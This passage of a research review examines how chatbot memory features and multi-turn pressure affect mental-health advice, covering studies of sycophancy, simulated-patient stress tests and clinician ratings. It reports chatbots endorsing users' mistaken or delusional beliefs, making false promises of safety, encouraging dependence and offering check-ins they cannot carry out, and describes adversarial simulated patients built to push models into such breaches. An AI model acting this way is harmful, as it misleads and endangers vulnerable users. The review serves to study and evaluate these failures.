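Companies publish little about how their memory features work, so *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) relied partly on accounts by people who had reverse-engineered them. These accounts describe a lasting store of facts about the user, a short list of dated summaries of recent chats that is added to each new session regardless of topic, and tools the model uses to add or delete notes.

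Each step can fail someone who is looking for advice. Extraction has to be selective, so it can drop a warning sign. The system that Min and colleagues built filters out incidental remarks before storage. This is sensible for trivial details, but it could also remove a passing mention of despair at the end of a long message about the rent.

Extraction can also turn temporary symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. Zaman and Hoque (2026) found this in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, which audited 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, along with the notes ChatGPT had saved. A user who wrote about one bad fortnight could appear in later sessions as a person with depression. Over 95% of the notes followed a message that contained no request to save anything. Zaman and Hoque looked for requests by matching phrases such as "remember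 this" in several languages, which will have missed some, though hardly enough to change the result. They studied an older version of the feature, and OpenAI's newer version, Dreaming, builds its notes from many conversations in the background.

Storage goes wrong when a note is kept after it stops being true, such as a note from March that a user "is living with her parents" when she has since moved out. Retrieval usually selects notes by similarity of topic, so a question about sleep brings up notes about sleep and may miss the one about a recent bereavement that explains the sleeplessness.

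Inserting a saved note into a new conversation can present a user's doubtful interpretation as fact, as with the note about the plotting sister. Such a note may omit both the user's doubts and what the chatbot said. If the chatbot had suggested other explanations for the sister's behaviour, the model would have no record of them in the next session.

### How memory affects agreement

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with context from real people. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot provided for the study to ask whatever they would normally ask one, averaging 90 queries each. The team then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong. Each conflict ended with a version of "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it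 didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

The models answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a memory profile that software had distilled from that history. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
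| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the user's side in roughly three quarters of cases where most readers would not have. However, the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more effect than the facts about the student. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that a model can be given a user's history without becoming more agreeable. Replies were limited to 75 words, which left little room for qualified agreement.

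Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, looked for the step that does the damage. They took 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas with an agreed answer. For each, language models produced a short conversation in which a user expresses a plausible misconception. A model then answered the question with no context, with the whole conversation before it, or with only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted. Sycophancy here is the share of questions the model got right with no context on which it switched to the wrong answer that the misconception favoured. The figures for GPT-5.2 are percentages:

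| What the model had before it | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No context (repeat runs) | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Full conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |

The dilemmas had two possible answers, and with Mem0's notes GPT-5.2 picked the right one 55.7% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate was 1.6% with the full conversation and 40.2% with Mem0.

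The notes did more harm than the conversation they came from because they left out the assistant's side. Mem0 stored an average of 1.3 notes per moral conversation, totaling about 47 tokens, and these mostly recorded what the user believed. When Bensal and colleagues had the assistant argue against the misconception instead of supporting it, sycophancy with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. With Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's replies, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. Sycophancy with Mem0 dropped to 6.9% when the user conceded the point. If someone closes the chat after an unwelcome answer without conceding, the assistant's objection may therefore be missing from the notes.

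Replacing Mem0's notes with a similarly short prose summary of both sides cut sycophancy on the dilemmas from 41.0% to 12.8%. Warning the model that memories might contain misconceptions reduced it only to 26.5%. Memory could also improve answers. When the user's stored belief was correct, the models corrected 72 to 87% of their wrong answers on the dilemmas.

These rates apply when a mistaken belief is already stored and the next question is about the same subject. Each memory store in the test held notes from a single conversation, while a real user may have hundreds of notes on other subjects, so the error rate over an ordinary week of use would be far lower than 41%.

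### Relevant notes, wrongly used

Xiang and colleagues set five tasks that depend on knowing when a memory should count. They tried seven memory systems, and for comparison gave the model the complete past dialogue. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the stronger of their two models:

| Task | Full past dialogue | Range across seven memory systems |
|---|---|---|
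| Answer a factual question without treating the user's past view as evidence | 61.7 | 56.3–63.4 |
| Keep a preference to the situations it was meant for | 79.0 | 28.0–83.0 |
| Follow evidence when it conflicts with what the user likes | 59.7 | 0.7–84.3 |
| Use the current preference after the user has changed it | 77.7 | 51.4–78.3 |
| Use a preference where it should shape the answer | 60.3 | 35.0–58.3 |

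The model scored 74.3% on the factual questions with no memory, and almost 13 points lower even with the complete dialogue. In the GPT-5.2 test, by contrast, the full conversation did little harm. Better extraction wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a past opinion can mislead a model even when nothing is missing from the record. The very wide ranges in the middle rows also make it unsafe to generalize about "memory", since two products running the same model could behave quite differently.

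Telling the model to use memory only when appropriate raised its score on conflicts with evidence by 31.6 points when it had the full dialogue, but lowered scores by 13 to 21 points on the task where it should have used the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" generally made answers worse, so a user who suspects that an old note is influencing the advice can't rely on that question to fix it.

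### Recall, updating and reasoning across sessions

Most tests of long-term memory measure whether a system can find and combine facts. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes the two most widely used, LongMemEval and LoCoMo. LongMemEval has 500 questions that test skills such as combining information from several sessions, working out when something was true, replacing an old fact with a newer one, and declining to answer when the user never gave the information. Its conversation histories average more than 100,000 tokens, according to *Organize then Retrieve* (2026). LoCoMo's questions are about conversations with hundreds of turns spread over many sessions.

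Bensal and colleagues ran a multiple-choice version of LoCoMo with ten options per question. Mem0 led to the right answer 73.6% of the time, and their summaries of both sides of the conversation did so 75.7% of the time, so including the chatbot's side did not reduce recall. They warn against comparing these figures with published LoCoMo scores, because the scoring differs. A system that gets about a quarter of such questions wrong is adequate for remembering restaurant preferences, but less so for remembering whether someone has stopped taking a medicine.

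High scores on these tests are weak evidence about sycophancy. Xiang and colleagues sorted the results from LongMemEval, LoCoMo and two similar tests. The system failed to find the information and answered wrongly in 47 to 66% of all cases, and it found the information but still answered wrongly in only 6 to 14%. On their own tasks, with a small model (Qwen3-8B), the pattern reversed for three of the memory systems, and about 61% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant note.

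When a user's preference had changed, the small model using Mem0 chose the current one 53% of the time if only the updated note came back, and 26% if the old note came back too. With another system, A-Mem, both notes came back almost every time, and the small model was right 24% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, was right 73% of the time with A-Mem. People going through a separation produce many such pairs of notes ("has moved out", "has moved back in"), often within a month.

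### What users gain from memory

The argument for memory is that it saves people from repeating themselves, makes advice more relevant and encourages people to disclose more. Someone who has to explain a divorce from the beginning every evening may give up. Some evidence that memory encourages disclosure comes from CareCall, a chatbot that makes public health check-ins. Its long-term memory made it feel more familiar to users and led them to disclose more about their health, according to Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*.

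Quan and colleagues tested a companion chatbot, PAIR, with 19 adults aged 18 to 33 who were not in psychological or psychiatric treatment. The participants completed 1,093 sessions over 14 days. Each evening PAIR's software summarized the day in up to 150 words for use in later sessions. The summary included recurring concerns, corrections from the user and whether earlier suggestions had helped. Average helpfulness ratings rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, and participants' messages became shorter. One participant had told PAIR about going straight home after work and feeling listless, then started visiting a café instead. PAIR later referred to the change and encouraged it, which it couldn't have done in a new chat with no record of earlier ones.

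The same people ran into most of the failures described earlier. Twelve of the 19 said that PAIR had forgotten something, and six described confusion about when events had happened. Nine said that corrections didn't last, or that they had given up making them. One felt it "relied too heavily on what I said in the onboarding session" and so treated occasional activities as daily habits. No group used PAIR without memory, and several participants said they had learned how to word things for it, so the small rise in helpfulness may be due as much to practice as to PAIR's memory.

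Companies that build these systems also report benefits. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at the company behind the system, compared structured notes with the full raw history across four models. An LLM judge scored replies for emotional intelligence from 1 to 5, based on whether they recognized and engaged with remembered feelings. The average was 3.70 with the full history and 4.12 with the notes, an increase of 11%. A reply can engage with someone's feelings and still endorse a mistaken belief, so this result is compatible with the rise in sycophancy reported elsewhere.

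*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports that automated health calls were 2.47 minutes longer for each additional reference to an earlier call, while satisfaction stayed the same. The report attributes deeper engagement to memory, but the link could also arise because longer calls leave more time to mention earlier ones. Feeling known may also deepen attachment to a chatbot, whether or not its advice improves.

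### Despair on Monday, an ordinary question on Friday

Suppose a woman who has lost her job spends Monday evening asking a chatbot about her finances. Near the end, she writes that she can't see the point of going on. On Friday she opens a new chat and asks how to find a good home for her cat. Most people who ask this are moving house or have developed an allergy, but giving away a pet can also be a sign that someone is thinking of suicide, and her message on Monday makes that worth asking about.

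| System | What the model has before it on Friday | What it can reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | The company's instructions and the question | Explain how to rehome a cat |
| General memory | Perhaps "lost her job" and "has a cat named Miso"; perhaps a summary of Monday's chat about money | Suggest low-cost options; notice the risk only if the despair survived extraction and retrieval |
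| Safety-specific note | "On Monday she wrote that she saw no point in going on. She did not say whether she was safe." | Answer, ask how she has been since Monday, and ask directly about suicidal thoughts |

Whether general memory helps can come down to small differences in a ranking. ZifaMem ranks notes by the formula

score = 0.35 × match with the question + 0.30 × strength + 0.35 × importance,

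where strength depends on such things as the note's age and how often the software has used it. With invented values, the note about the cat might match at 0.9 with strength 0.5 and importance 0.3, which gives 0.57. A note about Monday's despair might match at only 0.1, with strength 0.6 and importance 0.9, which gives 0.53. If there is room for one note, the model gets the cat. With room for several it probably gets both, provided the extraction step recognized the despair as important. At an importance of 0.3 its score drops to 0.32, below a good many notes about nothing much.

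A safety-specific note avoids this competition because the software inserts it whatever the topic. OpenAI's safety summaries work on a similar principle. The model still has to connect the note to the user's question, and *Before You Continue* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it will do so reliably. In its test, a conversation includes a time limit, such as when to stop drinking before sedation, and the user later asks an ordinary question that implies they are about to break it. Overall, the 13 models caught 30.5% of these violations, although they calculated elapsed time correctly 92.4% of the time when asked. Claude Opus 5 did far better than the rest, at 84.9%, but also raised the most false alarms, on 7% of harmless requests. The test used practical rules within single conversations, so it is only a parallel to Friday's question.

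Min and colleagues built simulated users from the chat histories of 22 people and ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each with an assistant that had memory. In two thirds of the simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. Only about 2% of the scored sessions contained explicitly bad advice, but the assistant often left out support that clinicians expected. When the simulated user never returned to the crisis, this support was missing in 59% of the scored sessions involving suicidal thoughts and 83% of those involving anxiety. When the user brought it up again, the figures were 31% and 67%. The support most often missing was following up and helping to plan a next step.

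A chatbot should not bring up Monday's conversation at every opportunity. Min and colleagues point out that an unprompted check-in could lower the risk of relapse or be an unwanted reminder. Someone who is asked about suicide whenever she mentions her cat may stop confiding in the chatbot or turn memory off.

### Gaps in the evidence

None of these experiments followed real people's use for more than about two weeks. Zaman and Hoque had years of some users' conversations, but they examined what ChatGPT saved, not how its advice affected anyone. The simulations by Min and colleagues cover 60 sessions with invented crises and don't measure anyone's wellbeing. All their assistants had memory, so the results can't show whether an assistant without memory would have done better or worse.

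Outside researchers also can't easily test the products people use. According to Jain and colleagues, companies don't offer their memory features through the interface researchers use to run models, so experiments rely on substitutes or commercial add-ons such as Mem0. A company could randomly assign consenting users to have memory on or off for six months, then compare the advice they get, how they fare and how often the model has access to an earlier warning sign when it is relevant. By adding a third group with safety-specific notes, the company could also measure how many useful check-ins those notes produce for each unwelcome one.

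## Simulated patients and clinicians' ratings

Testing how a chatbot responds to suicidal or psychotic people over many turns could harm the participants. Some researchers avoid this by having a second language model play the patient, which also lets them run the same case repeatedly and with several chatbots. Others give transcripts to clinicians, who rate the chatbot's responses.

### How a simulated-patient test works

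A simulated patient is a language model instructed to play a person in distress. A typical test has four parts:

- A profile describes the patient's age, circumstances, symptoms and way of writing, and what they want from the chatbot.
- A language model reads the profile and writes the patient's messages.
- The chatbot under test replies, without access to the profile.
- An LLM judge, which is another language model, scores the replies against written criteria.

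With *u* for the patient's messages and *r* for the replies, turn *t* works like this:

*u*ₜ = Patient(profile, *u*₁, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁)

*r*ₜ = Chatbot(*u*₁, *r*₁, …, *u*ₜ)

score = Judge(criteria, *u*₁, *r*₁, …, *u*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

Only the middle line describes the chatbot, but the simulated patient and the judge also affect the result. A patient instructed to keep pressing for agreement will expose more failures than one that behaves like an average user. A judge that counts any overconfident promise as a failure will report more failures than one that counts only dangerous advice. Failure rates from different tests are therefore not comparable.

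### *The Slow Drift of Support*

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, measured how long it takes a chatbot to overstep a boundary that a clinician would keep. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 patient profiles, played the patients and judged the replies. The team tested Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. A conversation ended at the first breach, or after 20 turns if there was none. A breach could be any of six kinds:

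- promising certainty or safety ("You will definitely be fine")
- taking on a professional role, such as doctor or case manager
- presenting itself as the user's main or only support
- confirming a harmful or distorted belief
- approving of self-harm or treating it as reasonable
- giving direct medical advice.

In one version of the test, the patient followed a planned course from everyday stress to harder requests, whatever the chatbot replied. In the other, GPT-5.2 looked for signs that the chatbot was giving in and used them to plan the patient's next message.

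| Chatbot | Conversations with a breach, fixed course | Average turn of first breach, fixed course | Average turn of first breach, adaptive patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98.0% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 78.0% | 8.69 | 4.02 |
| All three | 87.3% | 9.21 | 4.64 |

A breach occurred in 88% of conversations with the adaptive patient, almost the same share as with the fixed-course patient, but it took about half as many turns on average. These averages exclude conversations without a breach. Counting each of those as 20 turns raises the averages to about 6.5 turns for the adaptive patient and 10.6 for the fixed-course patient.

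Promises of certainty or safety made up 56.5% of breaches on the fixed course and 48.5% with the adaptive patient. Taking on a professional role accounted for 20.5% and encouraging dependence for 12.1%, while direct medical advice was uncommon. The patient's condition made a large difference. Patients with panic disorder always received a promise of safety. When the adaptive patient had delusions or paranoia, the breach was always endorsing a harmful belief.

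One simulated patient had recently stopped drinking, distrusted health services and wanted the chatbot to be his main support. Gemini agreed to nightly check-ins that would be "strict, and confidential", even though it mentioned that it could not start a conversation or notice a missed check-in.

"You will definitely be fine" is often harmless from a friend, but it can keep the anxiety going in people with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Cheng and colleagues therefore treat avoiding absolute guarantees as a core clinical boundary rather than a matter of tone. But a breach rate of 87% does not mean that 87% of the conversations would have hurt someone.

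It is also unclear how much drift the experiment shows. On the fixed course, the patient was supposed to begin with ordinary matters and raise the pressure gradually, so a first breach at turn 9 may only mark the patient's first request for something the chatbot should refuse. Testing whether the earlier turns had weakened the chatbot would require sending the same request in an empty chat and comparing the replies, much as Laban and colleagues did with their maths problems. *The Slow Drift of Support* has no such comparison. The early breaches with the adaptive patient suggest that well-aimed pressure matters at least as much as the length of the conversation.

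### The study of 810 conversations

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, built a larger test called SIM-VAIL. A revised version of the paper, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief, permit a risky action or become a close companion. The team ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns, with a median of eight. LLM judges scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including a general score for "concerning behavior".

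The general score was highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. Across users' aims, it was highest when they wanted the chatbot to glorify an extreme state or become someone to rely on, and lowest when they wanted reassurance. The low score for reassurance seems to conflict with *The Slow Drift of Support*, where reassurance was the most common failure. The difference probably comes from the scoring. Cheng and colleagues counted any absolute promise as a breach, while SIM-VAIL grades severity, so an overly soothing reply to someone with OCD scores lower than enthusiasm for a manic plan.

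Scores rose over the course of a conversation, most steeply with mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some worsened gradually or early on, and others worsened and then recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok. In 518 of the 810 conversations, at least one reply before the last turn scored 7 or higher. This happened in only two of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90 conversations. All nine models now have successors, so the ranking is out of date, but the gap between models shows that chatbots don't inevitably fail under this kind of pressure.

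Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute the rise to what they call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which supportive replies reinforce the user's problem and the user then prompts more of them. If a user believes that his neighbours are watching him, for example, the chatbot agrees and his belief grows firmer, which is the cycle that Dohnány and colleagues described. A reviewer for *Nature Medicine* objected that rising scores do not establish a loop, because a chatbot's replies might get worse in any conversation about a crisis, whatever the user writes.

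The team responded with two experiments on the conversations that had gone wrong, excluding the two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, they found the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more and replaced the user's message just before it with a calmer version. The chatbot's new reply scored much lower, so it had been reacting to the user. In the second, they kept the user's message and replaced the bad reply with a safer one. The chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower than in a matched conversation that kept the bad reply, and the reply five turns later was still 0.42 points lower.

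A University of Oxford announcement presents this as a route towards improvement. The effect is modest on a ten-point scale, although the simulated user's instructions to keep pushing may have limited it. The experiments also provide more evidence about how the chatbot responds to the user than about how the user responds to the chatbot. The simulated users became only slightly less forceful after a safer reply, and *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* leaves firm conclusions about users to future work with more realistic simulations.

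The preprint also suggests that reducing one kind of harm could make another worse. The evidence for this is weaker, because the team looked at which scores rose and fell together but did not test whether reducing one harm changed the others. A single scale from good to bad replies accounted for 62.4% of the variation, so a conversation that scored badly on one kind of risk usually scored badly on others too. A second scale, which separated harms of dependence and reassurance from harms such as stigma, accounted for 8.5%.

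### Searching for the worst conversation

Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, used a simulated client to look for the most harmful conversation they could produce. They list seven harms: toxic language, false statements, gaslighting, encouraging dependence, blaming the client, treating ordinary feelings as illness, and dismissing the client's concerns. The chatbot can take one of four roles in each harm, from "perpetrator", which starts and commits the harm, to "enabler", which goes along with harm that the client started. This gives 28 combinations to search.

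GPT-4o mini played the client in conversations of up to ten turns, using 58 profiles. It also judged each conversation's severity *S* from 1 to 5 and converted it to a score

*V* = (5 − *S*) / 4,

so that 1 is harmless and 0 is the worst result. If a conversation was not harmful enough, the software revised the client's approach and tried again, for up to five rounds. For each combination it kept the conversation with the lowest *V*.

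All eight chatbots failed nearly every time, with failure rates from 91.4% for MiniMax M2.5 to 99.7% for Gemma 4. Rates were highest for encouraging dependence, gaslighting and treating ordinary feelings as illness. But a conversation counted as a failure from severity 2 upwards, which corresponds to a *V* of 0.75, close to the harmless end. Repeated attempts also raise the rate. A chatbot that fails 40% of single attempts would fail at least once in five attempts 92% of the time, even if the client learned nothing between them. A persistent search therefore finds some fault in any of these models, which is useful to developers trying to locate the faults, but the failure rates don't measure how likely an ordinary conversation is to go wrong.

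### Tests of suicide risk and of counselling skill

VERA-MH deals with suicide risk. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), most of them at the mental health company Spring Health, gave each simulated user a set level of risk and had clinicians write the judge's criteria. The test measures whether a chatbot is safe, but not whether it helps.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) then compared an early version with clinicians' opinions. The scores were stable when the judge model was changed. The clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings, both for realism and for how well they conveyed the intended level of risk. This could make the scores misleading, because the judge may mark the chatbot down for missing a danger that the simulated user was meant to convey but didn't.

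MindEval, which Pombal and colleagues released in 2025, scores counselling skill over a whole conversation on a six-point scale. All 12 models they tested averaged below 4, and scores fell in longer conversations and with more severely ill patients.

### What experts found in early chatbots

Moore and colleagues (2025), a team led from Stanford, ran two often-cited experiments. In the first, they gave models short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked questions from stigma surveys, such as how willing the model would be to work closely with the person. The answers showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. In the second, they tested replies to messages that showed delusions, suicidal thoughts and other symptoms. Human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time and the models less than 80%. Some chatbots failed to question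 a user's statement that he was dead.

The study drew attention partly because people were already using such products as therapists. DHInsights reports that a Character.AI character called "Licensed CBT Therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy) had logged nearly 46 million interactions. Moore's figures describe models that are now old. SIM-VAIL does not repeat the experiment, but it examines some of the same issues in later models. It finds that newer models were generally safer, though simulated users with psychosis still drew some of the most concerning replies.

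Iftikhar and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, worked with trained peer counsellors, who held sessions with chatbots that had instructions to use CBT, and with licensed psychologists, who reviewed transcripts. They identified 15 ethical risks in five groups:

- ignoring the person's background and offering the same advice to everyone
- collaborating poorly, for instance by dominating the session or reinforcing a false belief
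- showing deceptive empathy, with phrases such as "I understand" that imply an experience the program has not had
- discriminating by gender, culture or religion
- handling crises badly, including by failing to refer people to help.

The list is useful for deciding what to look for, but it does not show how often any of the 15 occurs.

Experts' ratings of a chatbot also depend on how researchers present its work. In many earlier comparisons, raters saw one reply to one message. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) argues that such ratings do not generalize to a whole session. In that study, psychologists compared full CBT sessions by a language model with sessions by human peer counsellors. The model followed the CBT method more closely. The peer counsellors often strayed from it, but they showed more empathy and worked more closely with the client.

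### Chatbots marked as therapists

*Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed ratings. Behavioural activation treats depression by helping people plan rewarding activities and notice how these affect their mood. The team instructed GPT-4o to deliver a single session in seven phases, and used other copies of GPT-4o to simulate 48 depressed users aged 14 to 29. Ten clinicians (two licensed psychotherapists and eight advanced trainees) scored the sessions from 0 to 6 on a scale designed for human therapists, where 3 is satisfactory.

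| What the clinicians rated | Average score (0 to 6) |
|---|---|
| Safety of messages | 5.90 |
| Assessing the user's mood | 5.42 |
| Planning activities | 4.98 |
| Natural flow of conversation | 4.25 |
| Therapeutic rapport | 4.12 |
| Overall quality of the session | 3.94 |
| Helping the user track activities and mood | 3.02 |
| Explaining positive reinforcement | 2.92 |

The chatbot completed all seven phases every time, and 13 of the 14 components of the treatment averaged above 3. The clinicians found it clear, structured and safe. They mainly criticised its clinical reasoning, because it did not properly assess whether an activity, a reward or a way round an obstacle suited the user. For example, if a user who sleeps badly proposes gaming with friends until two in the morning, a good therapist would praise the wish for company but question the late finish, whereas a chatbot may just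 add the gaming to the plan to complete the phase.

*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports similar results from another study that scored a chatbot on a scale for human therapists. The chatbot showed a lot of empathy and could conduct a basic therapeutic conversation, but did not consistently adapt CBT techniques to the individual. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* describes an older comparison in which human therapists did better than ChatGPT-3.5 at setting an agenda, asking for feedback and applying CBT techniques.

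### The Limbic study

The most favourable result comes from a company that sells the system it tested. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a randomized, blinded study run for Limbic, a venture-funded company that sells mental health AI to health services. The 227 participants were real people, and each had a live session with a plain language model, the same model with Limbic's added software, or a licensed CBT therapist. The software assesses the clinical situation and guides the model's replies. Then 22 clinicians scored anonymous transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of skill in CBT.

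The augmented models scored 43% higher on average than the plain ones, and clinicians preferred them 83% of the time on criteria such as structure and avoiding harm. The augmented models also scored higher than the human therapists. According to Limbic's summary, 74.3% of AI sessions outscored "the top 10% of human therapy sessions", which presumably means they scored above the cutoff for that top 10%. Participants rated the AI and the human therapists about equally.

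The gain over the plain models is the more informative result, because each comparison uses the same underlying model and the added software helped with all four (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3). This suggests that some of the weaknesses in other studies come from using a general-purpose chatbot without such software. It also means that we can infer little about ChatGPT from a high score for Limbic's system.

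The comparison with therapists has other weaknesses. Intelligibberish's blog post *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* says that the study used six therapists and that all sessions took place in text. If so, the human scores depend heavily on which six therapists took part. Text also suits a language model, which can produce a full, well-organized reply in seconds, while a therapist loses tone of voice, facial expression and the use of silence. The rating scale measures visible technique, so the result shows that the augmented models displayed more CBT skill in writing. Limbic also reports better recovery among patients who had more exposure to its software, but the amount of exposure was not randomly assigned. Independent researchers would need to repeat the study before anyone could rely on its ranking of software above therapists.

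### Why empathy scores higher than adaptation

Empathy is easy to show in a single message. A chatbot needs little information about the user to name their feeling, acknowledge that their situation is hard and ask a gentle question. Language models are trained on many examples of such replies, and raters in preference training tend to reward them.

Adapting a treatment requires information from the whole conversation. The therapist has to notice that the client agreed to the last two suggestions without enthusiasm, remember that mornings are worst, and drop an exercise that is not working. Models are weak at this kind of revision even in maths problems, where they tend to patch an early answer instead of starting again. Raters can see this problem only if they read a full session, and they may also find that warm phrases repeated in every message no longer come across as empathy. This would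 explain why single replies impress people while psychologists in *Therapy as an NLP Task* preferred the human peers on empathy.

Developers also face a trade-off between flexibility and control. Kuhlmeier and colleagues found in early tests that a chatbot with more freedom followed the treatment less closely and gave inconsistent replies. They therefore made it go through the phases in a fixed order and limited each message to 30 words. These restrictions helped it complete every session but left it little room to adapt.

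Challenging a belief is harder still because it can look like a failure of empathy. A therapist separates the feeling from the claim. Saying "It must be frightening to feel watched" accepts the fear without agreeing that anyone is watching, while saying "You're right to be careful around them" accepts the belief as well. The two replies are equally warm, so training on people's preferences can easily favour the second.

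### How far to trust an LLM judge

An LLM judge can apply the same criteria to thousands of transcripts. In SIM-VAIL, scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.9 (1 would be perfect agreement), and rewording the judge's instructions made almost no difference. The scores are therefore repeatable, but they may not be right. If both models have learned that warm agreement is good support, they will miss the same bad replies and their scores will still agree.

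*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* also reports a check in which four models judged their own conversations and one another's. On average, a model scored its own replies 0.9 points lower for concerning behaviour than the other three did. The difference was 1.76 points for Grok 4 and 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This bias does not affect the main results of SIM-VAIL, because neither of the main judges was among the nine chatbots.

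Human experts provide a more independent check, though not a very firm one. For the same study, 27 doctors gave 491 ratings of single exchanges. Their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the LLM judge's, compared with only 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange, so the judge agreed with a typical doctor slightly better than another doctor did. But if doctors disagree this much, there is no clear standard for the judge to meet. Of the 11 who gave a specialty, nine were family or general doctors and one was an anaesthetist, so most were probably not specialists in mental health. The doctors also saw only one message and one reply at a time, so their ratings can support the scores for single turns but not a judgement about how a conversation developed. For whole conversations, the check came from one psychiatrist, an author of the study, whose scores agreed well with the judge's.

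Some disagreement is legitimate. Another reviewer of the paper pointed out that helping people see their experiences as normal is a basic part of good therapy for psychosis, and that a person who fears a relapse may make one more likely by anxiously watching every change of mood. "That sounds like an ordinary bad day" could be the right reply for this person but dangerous for someone whose symptoms are returning, and a judge can't tell which without knowing the patient.

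### Simulated patients are not patients

The 27 doctors gave the simulated users' messages an average of 4.14 out of 5 for realism, and only 1% of ratings were "clearly artificial". The clinicians in the behavioural activation study read entire sessions and gave the simulated users 2.75 out of 6 for authenticity, below the midpoint. Different models played the users, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, it makes sense that a model can write one convincing message more easily than it can simulate a convincing person for an hour, since real people change the subject, misremember, take offence and leave.

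The simulated users' instructions also push the results in predictable directions. Kuhlmeier and colleagues found their simulated patients very compliant, especially when naming enjoyable activities, and the clinicians rated them as easy to work with (1.23 out of 6 for difficulty). Severe depression often makes it hard to think of anything enjoyable, so the chatbot did not face one of the main difficulties of the treatment. In SIM-VAIL, *MHSafeEval* and *The Slow Drift of Support*, the simulated patient was there to put pressure on the chatbot. A chatbot probably looks better with compliant simulated patients than it would with real patients, and worse with simulated patients who put pressure on it than it would with most users.

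These tests are useful for comparing models under identical conditions, finding particular failures and checking whether a software change fixes them. None of them can measure harm to a person, since a simulated patient has no real symptoms that could get worse.

### One session and the twentieth

A course of CBT often takes 12 to 20 sessions, but most of this evidence comes from single sessions. Each user had one session with the behavioural activation chatbot, and Limbic's raters also scored single sessions. SIM-VAIL started every conversation afresh, stopped it at ten turns, and tested the models without the memory features and added safeguards of the consumer products. Someone who returns every night brings saved notes, habits and a growing attachment, and may want something quite different by the third week.

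A small number of good sessions also can't rule out a rare but serious failure. A chatbot that made no dangerous mistakes in 48 sessions could still plausibly make one as often as every 16 sessions, or about every two weeks for someone who talks to it every evening. Clinicians can't read enough transcripts to rule out such a rate for every kind of user, which is a good reason to use LLM judges despite their faults.

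Testing the twentieth session properly would require a simulated patient whose behavior reflects the previous 19, including what it has stopped telling the chatbot. The 60-session simulations by Min and colleagues come closest. The main failure they found was that the chatbot did not follow up after a crisis, which a judge looking for bad replies in a single conversation would have missed.

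## What the records of real conversations show

Records of real conversations, unlike tests with simulated patients, come from people whom a chatbot can help or harm. Some are chat logs that users hand over themselves, which give detailed accounts of a few people in serious trouble. Companies also analyse samples of the chats on their servers, and these provide rates for ordinary use.

### Nineteen people who said a chatbot had harmed them

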